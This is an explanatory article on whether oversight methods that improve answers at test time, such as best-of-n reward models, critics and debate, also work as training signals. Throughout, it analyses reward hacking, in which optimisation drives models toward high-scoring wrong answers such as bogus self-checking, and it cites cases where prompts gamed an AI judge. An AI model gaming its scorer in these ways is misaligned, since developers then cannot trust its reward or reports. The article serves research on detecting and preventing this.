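# Whether oversight methods that help at test time also help as training signals

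## Two uses of the same oversight method

An oversight method is a procedure for judging, choosing or correcting the output of an AI model, which in this literature nearly always means a large language model. At test time (also called inference), developers apply the method to a finished model, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, and the method picks or corrects an answer to give the user a better one. In training, the same method supplies the training signal, which determines which outputs the model becomes more likely to produce. A method that does well at test time is an obvious candidate for training, and trying it on a finished model takes far less compute than a training run, so it would be useful to know how well test-time results predict training results. Sometimes they predict them well, but a scorer that picks excellent answers from a fixed model can also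 make a model worse when that model is trained on its scores.

### Five methods, one question

Suppose a language model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3, and it answers correctly about half the time. Fifty of the numbers are multiples of 2 and 33 are multiples of 3. Adding these counts the 16 multiples of both twice, so the correct answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. Forgetting to subtract the overlap gives 83.

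Best-of-n means sampling n solutions, scoring each one and returning the highest-scoring one. The scorer is usually a reward model, a model trained to give answers a number. That number is a proxy score because it stands in for the gold reward, the true measure of success. Here, the gold reward is whether the final answer is 67.

In process supervision, a process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution, while an outcome reward model (ORM) gives the complete solution one score for its likely correctness. A good PRM would give a low score to the line where the solution adds 50 to 33 and stops. Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires a rule for combining the step scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list the last score, the lowest score and the product of all the scores as common choices.

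A majority vote, also called self-consistency, needs no scorer. If nine of 16 solutions give the answer 67, five give 83 and two give other answers, the vote returns 67. The vote fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right. A good reward model could still find the correct minority in that case.

A critic is a model that assesses another model's answer in writing. For example, it might note that 6, 12 and 18 appear in both lists. The model that wrote the answer can use the critique to revise its answer, or a judge can use the critique to decide whether to accept the answer.

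Debate goes one step further by setting models against each other. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which credits the idea to Irving and colleagues in 2018, describes two powerful AI systems arguing about whether an output is correct while a human judges the outcome. In many experiments, a weaker model replaces the human. If one debater defends the answer 83 and the other points to the number 6, for example, the judge only has to check whether 6 is a multiple of both 2 and 3, which is much easier than solving the problem.

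### Acting on the answers or on the model

At test time, the method affects only the model's answers. The weights stay the same, so the developer has to run the 16 samples, the critic, or the debate again for each new question. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, calls these uses training-free. Training has to put the improvement into the weights, because the trained model usually answers without a vote or critic.

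A developer can use an oversight method for training in two ways. The first is to make training data. The developer samples many solutions to many questions, keeps the ones the method scores highly, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce them. Wu calls this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The developer can also fine-tune on solutions that a model has corrected after a critique. The second way is to use the method's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, the method scores them, and those scores are used to update the model before it produces the next round.

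The difference matters because the scorer in reinforcement learning keeps scoring answers from a model that its own earlier scores have shaped. A fine-tuning set is fixed text, written by the old model, that a person can read before using it.

With an answer key, the question about multiples wouldn't need these oversight methods. A program could check each answer against 67 and training could use the result directly, which is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers still study oversight methods on maths questions because they can withhold the key from the method and then use it to check the results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) kept the reference answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results, with a separate RLVR run as a rough upper limit for comparison.

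### Three measurements

Papers on oversight report three quantities that are easy to confuse. Verdict accuracy is how often the method is right about a given answer. Selected-answer quality is how often the final answer is right after picking, voting or revising. Trained-model quality is how often the model is right after training, normally without the oversight method's help.

Two reward models with the same verdict accuracy can differ greatly in how well they work for best-of-n selection. Suppose each misjudges 5% of the solutions that a model writes, so that its verdict accuracy is 95%. If the first reward model's errors are all low scores for correct solutions, best-of-16 hardly suffers, because the 16 solutions nearly always include another correct one with a high score. If the second's errors are all top scores for wrong solutions, there is about a 56% chance that at least one of these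 is among the 16, in which case best-of-16 returns a wrong solution.

Real scorers show a milder version of this. Liu and colleagues tested six PRMs on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution, and then used the same PRMs to guide selection and search. PRMs that scored higher on ProcessBench generally gave better test-time results, but Skywork-PRM-7B scored only moderately on ProcessBench and came first in four of the six test-time comparisons.

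Trained-model quality is even less directly tied to verdict accuracy, because training changes the answers that the scorer has to judge. Some papers that use training terms study verdicts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate improves reward labels. A better label is a better verdict, but it may not produce a better model. Kenton and colleagues separately tracked the reward, the judge's agreement with the answer key and the model's accuracy through training, so they could report that debate kept the judge reliable for longer than training without a critic did.

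### How a score changes a model

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses some form of policy gradient. The policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. It writes a group of answers to a question, and the oversight method scores them. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, often the group's average score, and adjusts the weights so that answers above the baseline become more probable and answers below it less probable, in proportion to the gap. In symbols, the direction of the update is the average of

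(score − baseline) × ∇ log π(answer | question),

where π is the policy and ∇ marks the direction in weight space that raises the log probability fastest. Well-known algorithms such as PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they work out the baseline and how they limit the size of each update.

That expression does not include the gold reward. Suppose the reward model gives nine of 16 solutions, all correct, a score of 1 and six wrong ones a score of 0. It gives the last solution, which is also wrong but ends with a page of bogus checking, a score of 1.5. The average is about 0.66, so each correct solution gets a push of 0.34 and the one with bogus checking gets a push of 0.84, about two and a half times as strong.

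If that continues, the result is reward hacking, in which optimisation raises the proxy score while the gold reward stalls or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the problem to compressing a rich goal into a single score. Very different answers can then get the same score, and a valid proof may score no better than a fabricated argument. Optimisation then drifts towards whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. This can happen even when the weights don't change. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which a change to the prompt raised the pass rate on one of an AI judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

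The standard brake in training is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most training on human preferences still uses one as of 2026. It relies on the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take the answers that the new policy gives, work out how many times likelier each has become than it was under the starting model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Training then maximises

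average score − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. In the best possible policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(score/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, writes the same result as a ratio, which is easier to think with: training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(difference in score/β).

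### How far each role can move the model

Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of answers, but only by a limited amount. It can only return an answer that it has drawn at least once in n tries, so no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was. The KL divergence from the original distribution therefore cannot exceed log n.

Ranking all possible answers by score gives a tighter bound. If u, between 0 and 1, is the position of a random draw in that ranking, the highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence of that density from a uniform one is log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms. Researchers long quoted this as the exact value for best-of-n, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and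 one bad, for which the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), however large n becomes. The formula is close to the true value when every answer is improbable and n is not too large.

The bound is about 1.84 for n = 16 and still only 5.9 for n = 1,000. This is why *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats best-of-n as limiting KL divergence by itself, unless n grows exponentially.

In this example, both roles use the same flawed scorer. A model answers correctly half the time, and once in 10,000 samples it produces an exploit, a wrong answer that gets a high score. Correct answers score 1, exploits score 1.5 and all other answers score 0. The table treats each kind of answer as a single outcome and assumes that training reaches its exact optimum.

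| | Correct | Exploit | Average proxy score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best-of-16 | 99.8% | 0.16% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Training, β = 0.1 | 97.1% | 2.9% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Training, β = 0.05 | 18.5% | 81.5% | 1.41 | 7.2 |

Best-of-16 selection looks very good. Training with β = 0.1 looks nearly as good, although the exploit is 18 times as common as under selection. With β halved to 0.05, the model is wrong four times out of five, yet its proxy score is higher than in either of the other two cases.

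The jump occurs because the exploit's extra half point multiplies its odds relative to correct answers by exp(0.5/β). Those odds start at one exploit for every 5,000 correct answers. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 148, so exploits remain rare. At β = 0.05 it is about 22,000, and exploits outnumber correct answers. The two are equally common near β = 0.059, and a developer lowering β would see no warning in the proxy score before that point.

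Selection can do the same damage, but it needs about 17,000 samples per question to return the exploit 81.5% of the time. At that point, its distribution and KL divergence are practically the same as those of the model trained at β = 0.05. Both uses can therefore produce the same result here, but selection requires about a thousand times as many samples to reach it, while training gets there with a smaller β.

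A real training run may stop well short of the optimum, and it can only reinforce an exploit that it samples. The need to sample the exploit gives limited protection, because a run that draws a million answers would meet this one about a hundred times even if its probability never rose. A best-of-16 test on 500 questions draws only 8,000 answers and has a 45% chance of never sampling it.

All this depends on the exploit being rare. Wahi works through a similar example with five possible answers and two faulty scorers. The first scorer overrates answers that the model seldom gives. With this scorer, true quality starts at 0.31, rises to about 0.68 with selection and 0.67 with KL-penalised training, and then falls in both with further optimisation. The second scorer overrates a worthless answer that the model already gives half the time, so both selection and training lower quality from the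 start. With 16 samples, selection returns the worthless answer almost every time. A best-of-n test would reveal the second scorer's fault within a few questions, so a bad test-time result is a more reliable guide to training than a good one.

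## Reward models: picking the best answer and training the model

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for reward models and tests whether high scores on it go with good results in best-of-n selection and in training. They do for best-of-n selection, but the link is much weaker for training. The three reward models that were best at selecting answers were among the worst to train on.

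### The same reward models in both roles

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is correct, and gets a point if it scores that answer highest. Guessing would score 25%.

To measure how well reward models select answers, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with eight billion parameters that had not yet gone through preference training, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they picked, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Malik and colleagues had also tried generating the answers with stronger models, but most of those answers were already right, so a good reward model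 could improve the results only slightly. The 0.87 therefore applies to a setting where better selection can make a larger difference.

The training experiments used PPO with 17 reward models. Every run used a KL penalty and started from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with a Tulu base and matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
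| Three deliberately bad ones with a Tulu base | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three with a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two with a Tulu base and different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

In the first row, the reward models' benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the trained policies finish within 1.2 points of each other. The policy reached 60.2 with the lowest-scoring reward model (49.8) and 59.8 with the highest-scoring one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, reached 60.3 with the same kind of data. Perhaps this policy can't score much above 60 with this data, in which case any decent reward model would get it there.

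The third row shows the more damaging of two mismatches. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu model come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. Given the same preference data and settings, two reward models with a Tulu base took the policy to 59.5 and 60.3, while one with a Llama Instruct base took it to only 56.4. Yet the Llama-based reward model was slightly better at selection, scoring 54.7 against 53.6 and 53.0 for the Tulu-based ones. Malik and colleagues repeated the training runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap in policy scores remained.

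The other mismatch is between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in PPO. Two reward models were trained only on Skywork, a preference dataset, then used in PPO on prompts from the Tulu dataset. The resulting policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. With a reward model trained on both datasets, using the same base model and settings as the one behind the 58.5 score, the policy scored 60.4.

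The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among the Tulu model's answers, so misjudging those answers can't be why ancestry matters so much. The problem more likely starts once training changes those answers. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own base model's family higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model might therefore reward the policy for sounding like Llama, but nobody has shown that this causes the lower results.

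They advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model and not the finished checkpoint, which means rerunning the training method from their own policy with their own prompts. For best-of-n, picking a reward model from the top of the benchmark is still reasonable.

### How much weight 17 models can bear

Across all 17 reward models, the best-of-16 average and the PPO average have a correlation of about 0.85, but nearly all of it comes from one reward model, which learned from flipped preferences and lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.2. Removing the next-worst selector as well makes it about −0.4, because the Llama-based reward models are the best at selecting answers but train the policy poorly. A best-of-n test would have identified the very bad reward models here but would not have helped a developer choose among the rest.

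The evidence for the ancestry effect is also narrow. PPO is awkward to run when the reward model and the policy split text into tokens differently, so Malik and colleagues used only reward models that share the Tulu tokenizer. The evidence comes from three reward models in one closely related family, and a reward model built on a more distant base could do better or worse.

A subtler problem is that they report each model's best intermediate checkpoint across various training settings, so a run that climbs to 60 and stays there gets the same score as one that climbs to 60 and then collapses. This is a fair way to measure how much a reward model can help, but it hides reward hacking, which tends to appear late in training and can only be seen in the whole training curve.

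### Past the peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested reward models in both roles. Having people rate answers throughout every run would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and defined its score as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy in two ways: best-of-n, which picks the answer the proxy scores highest, and PPO, which trains the model on the proxy's scores. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

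Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Both constants differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less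 reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

A best-of-n experiment with the same KL divergence as a training run does not predict how the run will turn out. At equal KL divergence, best-of-n had gone further than PPO in both its gains and its damage. Best-of-n changes probabilities only according to the score, and its KL divergence grows roughly with log n. PPO builds each step on the one before, so its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. KL divergence also counts every change to the policy, including changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score, and a small but well-aimed change can transform a model's behaviour while adding very little KL divergence.

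Best-of-n and PPO look much more alike when we measure optimisation by the proxy score. The remaining difference is that PPO at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but later reached a higher peak. So training on a flawed scorer isn't always worse than using it to pick answers, provided that somebody knows when to stop training.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not raise the gold score that PPO reached at a given KL divergence, and its effect resembled stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

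They also explain why ordinary noise can't account for the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for luck, and only a fraction of the apparent gain is real:

variance of gold ÷ (variance of gold + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real improvement. That fraction stays the same however hard one optimises, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. For it to fall, the errors must be of a different kind, such as errors concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, like the rare exploit in the earlier example.

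### What later work changed

The exact shape of the reinforcement learning curve now looks less important than it did in 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula for that curve to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward. The formula fitted well, so over-optimisation does not require a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

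Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Increasing the KL divergence therefore stops helping once it passes roughly log M, apart from a constant that depends on how many of the comparisons are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as much data raises this limit by only about 2.3 units. For best-of-n, whose KL divergence is close to log n − 1, that allows about ten times as many samples. The gain grows very slowly, increasing by a factor of about 1.4 when the number of comparisons goes from a thousand to a million.

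Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller proxies, and the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It held for best-of-n and for policy tilting, which reweights the starting model's answers by their scores. Neither method proceeds step by step as PPO does, and it was for PPO that Gao and colleagues found KL divergence unreliable as a common scale.

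More recent models still have this problem, even at test time. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, best-of-n answers from a small Llama model reached 79.3% accuracy on grade-school maths and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that looked unusual for the starting model raised the maths accuracy at n = 512 to 81.1%. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes another remedy, Best-of-Tails, which estimates the shape of the upper tail of the scores and selects more or less cautiously accordingly. Both remedies correct how answers are selected, and their success doesn't establish that the corrected scores would be safe to train on.

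In training, the decline can come very early. *GRAM* (2025) proposes a new kind of reward model and compares it with others in PPO runs. With the other reward models, gold scores began to fall early in training while proxy scores rose. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a 476-step reinforcement learning run on legal questions in which accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, which would not have alarmed a developer watching it. Training software often logs an average per token, so that figure may not be comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

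### Equal at selection, unequal at training

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If one cubed every score, the same answer would win. A policy gradient also uses the distances between scores, because bigger gaps mean stronger pushes. Two reward models can therefore rank every set of answers identically and still produce different policies. (The spread of the scores also affects how fast a policy learns, which the next section takes up.)

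An experiment in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a case. It used preference data in which the annotators disagree. Suppose three of five people prefer answer A to answer B. One reward model was trained on the majority label, which records only that A won. Another was trained on the vote share, which leads it to give A and B similar scores. A third, the Gaussian model, gave each answer an average score and a variance. The policy was a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score.

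The three reward models performed similarly in best-of-n with up to 64 answers. In PPO, the majority-label and Gaussian models quickly degraded the policy. Accuracy on the original RewardBench would not have predicted the majority-label model's failure, since it scored 75.9% there and the vote-share model scored 71.7%. On a second benchmark, the vote-share model scored higher, at 59.3% against 57.1%.

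Majority labels train a reward model to give widely different scores to answers that people found nearly equal, and PPO then optimizes strongly for those differences. That would explain why this reward model did well at picking answers but badly as a training signal. Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, and their experiment does not isolate the effect of the size of the score differences.

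Their own solution gives each answer two anchors, which are yes-or-no labels for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Preferences alone can't determine the scale of a Gaussian reward model, because doubling every average and standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Two such labels are enough to determine both the average and the variance. Reward models trained this way did best in best-of-n and remained stable in PPO. The improvement may not come entirely from settling the scale, though. The labels come from other scorers, one of which gets 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so the new reward models also learned from a stronger teacher.

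Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern in *Personalized RewardBench*. Their benchmark tests whether a reward model can identify which of two good answers suits a particular user. Using a very small policy, they tested six reward models both for best-of-16 selection and for PPO training. The models ranked in the same order in both, except that the fourth and fifth swapped places.

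Selection and training differed in the size of their effects. The starting policy scored 0.136. Selection improved on it with every reward model, giving scores between 0.179 and 0.226. PPO gave scores between 0.077 and 0.333, more than doubling the starting score with the best reward models but leaving two of the six trained policies worse than the one they started from. A developer who had seen only the selection results could have guessed which reward model would do best in training, but would not have known that the last-placed one, which still improved on the starting policy at test time, would nearly halve the policy's score in training. These PPO runs had no KL penalty, which probably made the highest and lowest scores more extreme.

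Ma and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim that their benchmark predicts performance in both roles well. The rank correlation between benchmark and outcome is 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, and a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. They measured each model's accuracy precisely, using hundreds of questions, but more questions can't make up for having only six reward models. In their data, the best-of-n results predict the PPO results far better than the benchmark predicts either.

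The reward models in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) did well both at picking answers and at training a model. They compare two answers and write out their reasoning before naming the better one. Choosing among 32 answers to each question in maths, science and general knowledge, the larger model picked a correct answer 77.4% of the time and the smaller one 66.8%, compared with 56.0% for GPT-4o on the same candidates. When the larger model provided the reward in reinforcement learning, a policy's accuracy improved steadily on two of the same benchmarks, without any answer key. That run included no other reward model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether this training signal works better than others.

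A second experiment compared GPT-4o and the two reasoning models as sources of training labels. Each labelled the preferred answers for the same 80,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a Qwen model was trained on each set of labels with DPO. On a test of difficult instructions, the Qwen model scored 18.3 before this training. It scored 51.9 after training on GPT-4o's labels, 53.8 with the smaller reasoning model's and 55.4 with the larger one's, so any of the three sets was enough to produce most of the improvement. The order is the same as in selection, but the larger reasoning model's lead over GPT-4o fell from 21 points to 3.5, and the error ranges of those two scores overlap.

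The design of the reinforcement learning run may also have helped. Each answer had four matches against other answers to the same question, and its reward was an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, calculated from its wins and losses. Because an answer can do no better than win all its matches, exploiting one quirk of the scorer can't produce an enormous reward.

### Training on the selected answers

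Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model on the answers that best-of-n picked, so that it learns to produce such answers without the selection step. BOND (best-of-n distillation) has the same goal but works more directly, by training the policy to match the distribution of answers that best-of-n would produce.

A model trained to imitate best-of-n has the same limits as best-of-n. Even if it imitated best-of-16 perfectly, it would move no further from the starting model than best-of-16 does. The size of the gaps between scores would also make no difference, so a wrong answer that scores above every correct one would gain just as much from a small lead as from a large one.

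The limit applies to one round, but developers often repeat the process. After the first round, each of the model's draws is already like the best of 16 from the original model, so the best of 16 in the second round matches the best of 256 from the original. The third round matches the best of 4,096 and the fourth the best of 65,536, which is more than the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried.

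Take the earlier example of an exploit that appears in one in 10,000 answers. If the same reward model picks the answers in every round and the model imitates them perfectly, the exploit makes up 0.16% of the model's answers after one round, 2.5% after two, 34% after three, and nearly all of them after four.

Real fine-tuning imitates less exactly, so the pace would vary. The data route offers a natural place to stop and check the training set. About one example in 40 in the second round's training set would contain the exploit, so someone who read a few hundred would very probably find it and could correct the reward model before the third round.

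## Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be a poor training signal, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy-gradient training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy tends to write, even if it ranks them correctly. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

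### Two reward models

Suppose each prompt has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the policy gives each half the time. Reward model A always scores the right answer 0.51 and the wrong answer 0.50. Reward model B scores one answer 1 and the other 0, but on one prompt in ten it gives the 1 to the wrong answer.

Best-of-16 with A fails only if all 16 samples are wrong, so it almost always returns the right answer. With B, it does so on about 90% of prompts.

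KL-penalised training at β = 0.05 reverses the order. By the odds formula given earlier, training on A multiplies the right answer's odds by exp(0.01/0.05), or about 1.22, which raises its probability from 50% to only 55%. Training on B multiplies the odds of the answer B scores higher by exp(1/0.05), or about 485 million, so the policy nearly always gives that answer and is right 90% of the time.

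Razin and colleagues prove that, for any policy and any n, no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one at best-of-n. A perfectly accurate reward model ranks answers in the same order as the gold reward, so it always picks the best answer in the sample.

### Reward variance and the theorem

Reward variance measures how far apart a reward model puts the answers that a policy actually writes. For one prompt, it is the average of

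(score − average score)²

over the policy's answers. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. In the example it is 0.000025 for A and 0.25 for B, a ratio of 10,000. Answers that the policy almost never writes hardly count, so a reward model can separate good essays from terrible ones and still have a low variance for a policy that writes only decent essays.

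Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a given amount is at least

C ÷ V^(1/3).

This holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy score. The constant C depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Dividing every score gap by 100 divides V by 10,000 and raises the minimum training time about 22-fold. For a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every answer, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger bound with a square root in place of the cube root, so the same division raises the minimum 100-fold. In the two-answer example without a KL penalty, A takes exactly 100 times as long as B to move a tabular policy the same distance.

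The proof bounds the policy gradient by splitting answers into two groups. Answers whose scores lie within some distance c of the average together contribute at most an amount proportional to c. Answers further away can contribute more, but by Chebyshev's inequality their total probability is at most V/c², where V is the variance of the scores, so their contribution is at most proportional to V/c². Setting c to the cube root of V makes both limits proportional to V^(1/3).

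Razin and colleagues show that when reward variance is low, the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly, so the policy has to cross the flat region slowly.

The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and exact gradients averaged over every possible answer, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few samples. The network's sensitivity to its weights could also grow during training, which would weaken the bound. And the theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. *MMR1* (2025) gives a lower bound on progress instead, showing that one small step raises the average reward by at least an amount proportional to the variance. But it assumes that the gradient is large wherever the variance is large, which is most of what one would want to prove. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives an upper limit, as the theorem does, by bounding the gradient on a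 prompt by the square root of the prompt's reward variance.

Razin and colleagues also prove that, for a tabular policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model in their proof gives one truly good answer a high score and all the others low scores in a scrambled order. Training moves quickly towards the good answer, and the scrambling does little harm because all the other answers are losing probability anyway.

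### What happened with real models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with the reward model ArmoRM supplying the gold reward. They used ArmoRM's preferences to train five proxy reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers rather than the dataset. The sixth proxy was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which preserved the ranking of answers to each prompt. They put all the reward models on a common scale, then trained the policy three times with each, using a KL penalty of 0.05.

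| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, unchanged | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken ArmoRM raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on the unchanged ArmoRM was also slower than training on one of the proxies that imitated it. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Accurate reward models also reached a given gold score with less KL divergence, so a developer who has time for longer training has good reason to prefer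 one.

The unchanged ArmoRM is the more convincing case because it separated the policy's answers less than any of the five proxies did, even without any changes to its scores. Shrinking the scores on half the prompts is close to training on only the other half, and few real reward models would fail that way.

After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold score, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and accuracy's poor result is due in large part to the artificial one. In four further sets of runs with a smaller Pythia model, variance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gold score, although its correlation with the rise in the proxy score was still 0.66 to 0.94. Variance is therefore a good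 predictor of how fast training will raise the proxy score, but it predicts much less reliably whether the gold score will also rise.

### Good for one policy and bad for another

Reward variance depends on the policy's answers, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can depend on the policy, even when the policies start with the same gold score. They also trained several policies with four public reward models. The table shows the reward models' scores on the original RewardBench in the first row, followed by the rise in gold score for three of the policies.

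| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best reward model for the fine-tuned Llama and the worst for the Instruct version of the same model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all three policies, and its own scores rose the most during training, but it was the least accurate and never produced the largest gain in gold score.

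Variance and accuracy don't explain all the results in the table. On the Instruct model, RM-Tulu-V2-8B had a higher variance than GRM-Gemma-2-2B (0.299 against 0.261) and was more accurate on both kinds of answers, yet it trained the policy slightly less well. RM-Tulu-V2-8B's lead on the fine-tuned Llama also depended on the training algorithm. When Razin and colleagues switched from RLOO to GRPO, all four reward models finished between 0.274 and 0.290 on that policy, within the error ranges. Like the ancestry effect that Malik and colleagues found, these results are a reason to test a reward model with the policy it will train, but they don't identify a single property to test for.

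### Changing the scale

Reward model A does poorly in the example partly because its scores are on a small scale. With β lowered from 0.05 to 0.002, training on A would reach 99%, well ahead of B. The gradients would still be small, so the developer would also need a higher learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser, makes much of that correction automatically by dividing each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients.

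A lower β magnifies A's mistakes along with everything else. If A scored the earlier one-in-10,000 exploit at 0.53, the same small score gaps that slow learning would keep the exploit negligible at β = 0.05. At β = 0.002, the exploit would make up about 81% of the trained policy's answers.

One β for all prompts also can't correct a reward model whose scores are close together on some prompts and far apart on others. GRPO deals with this by subtracting the group's average from each score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If eight of 16 answers are right, A's scores become +1 and −1, the same as B's. A is now the better teacher because it pushes in the right direction on every prompt.

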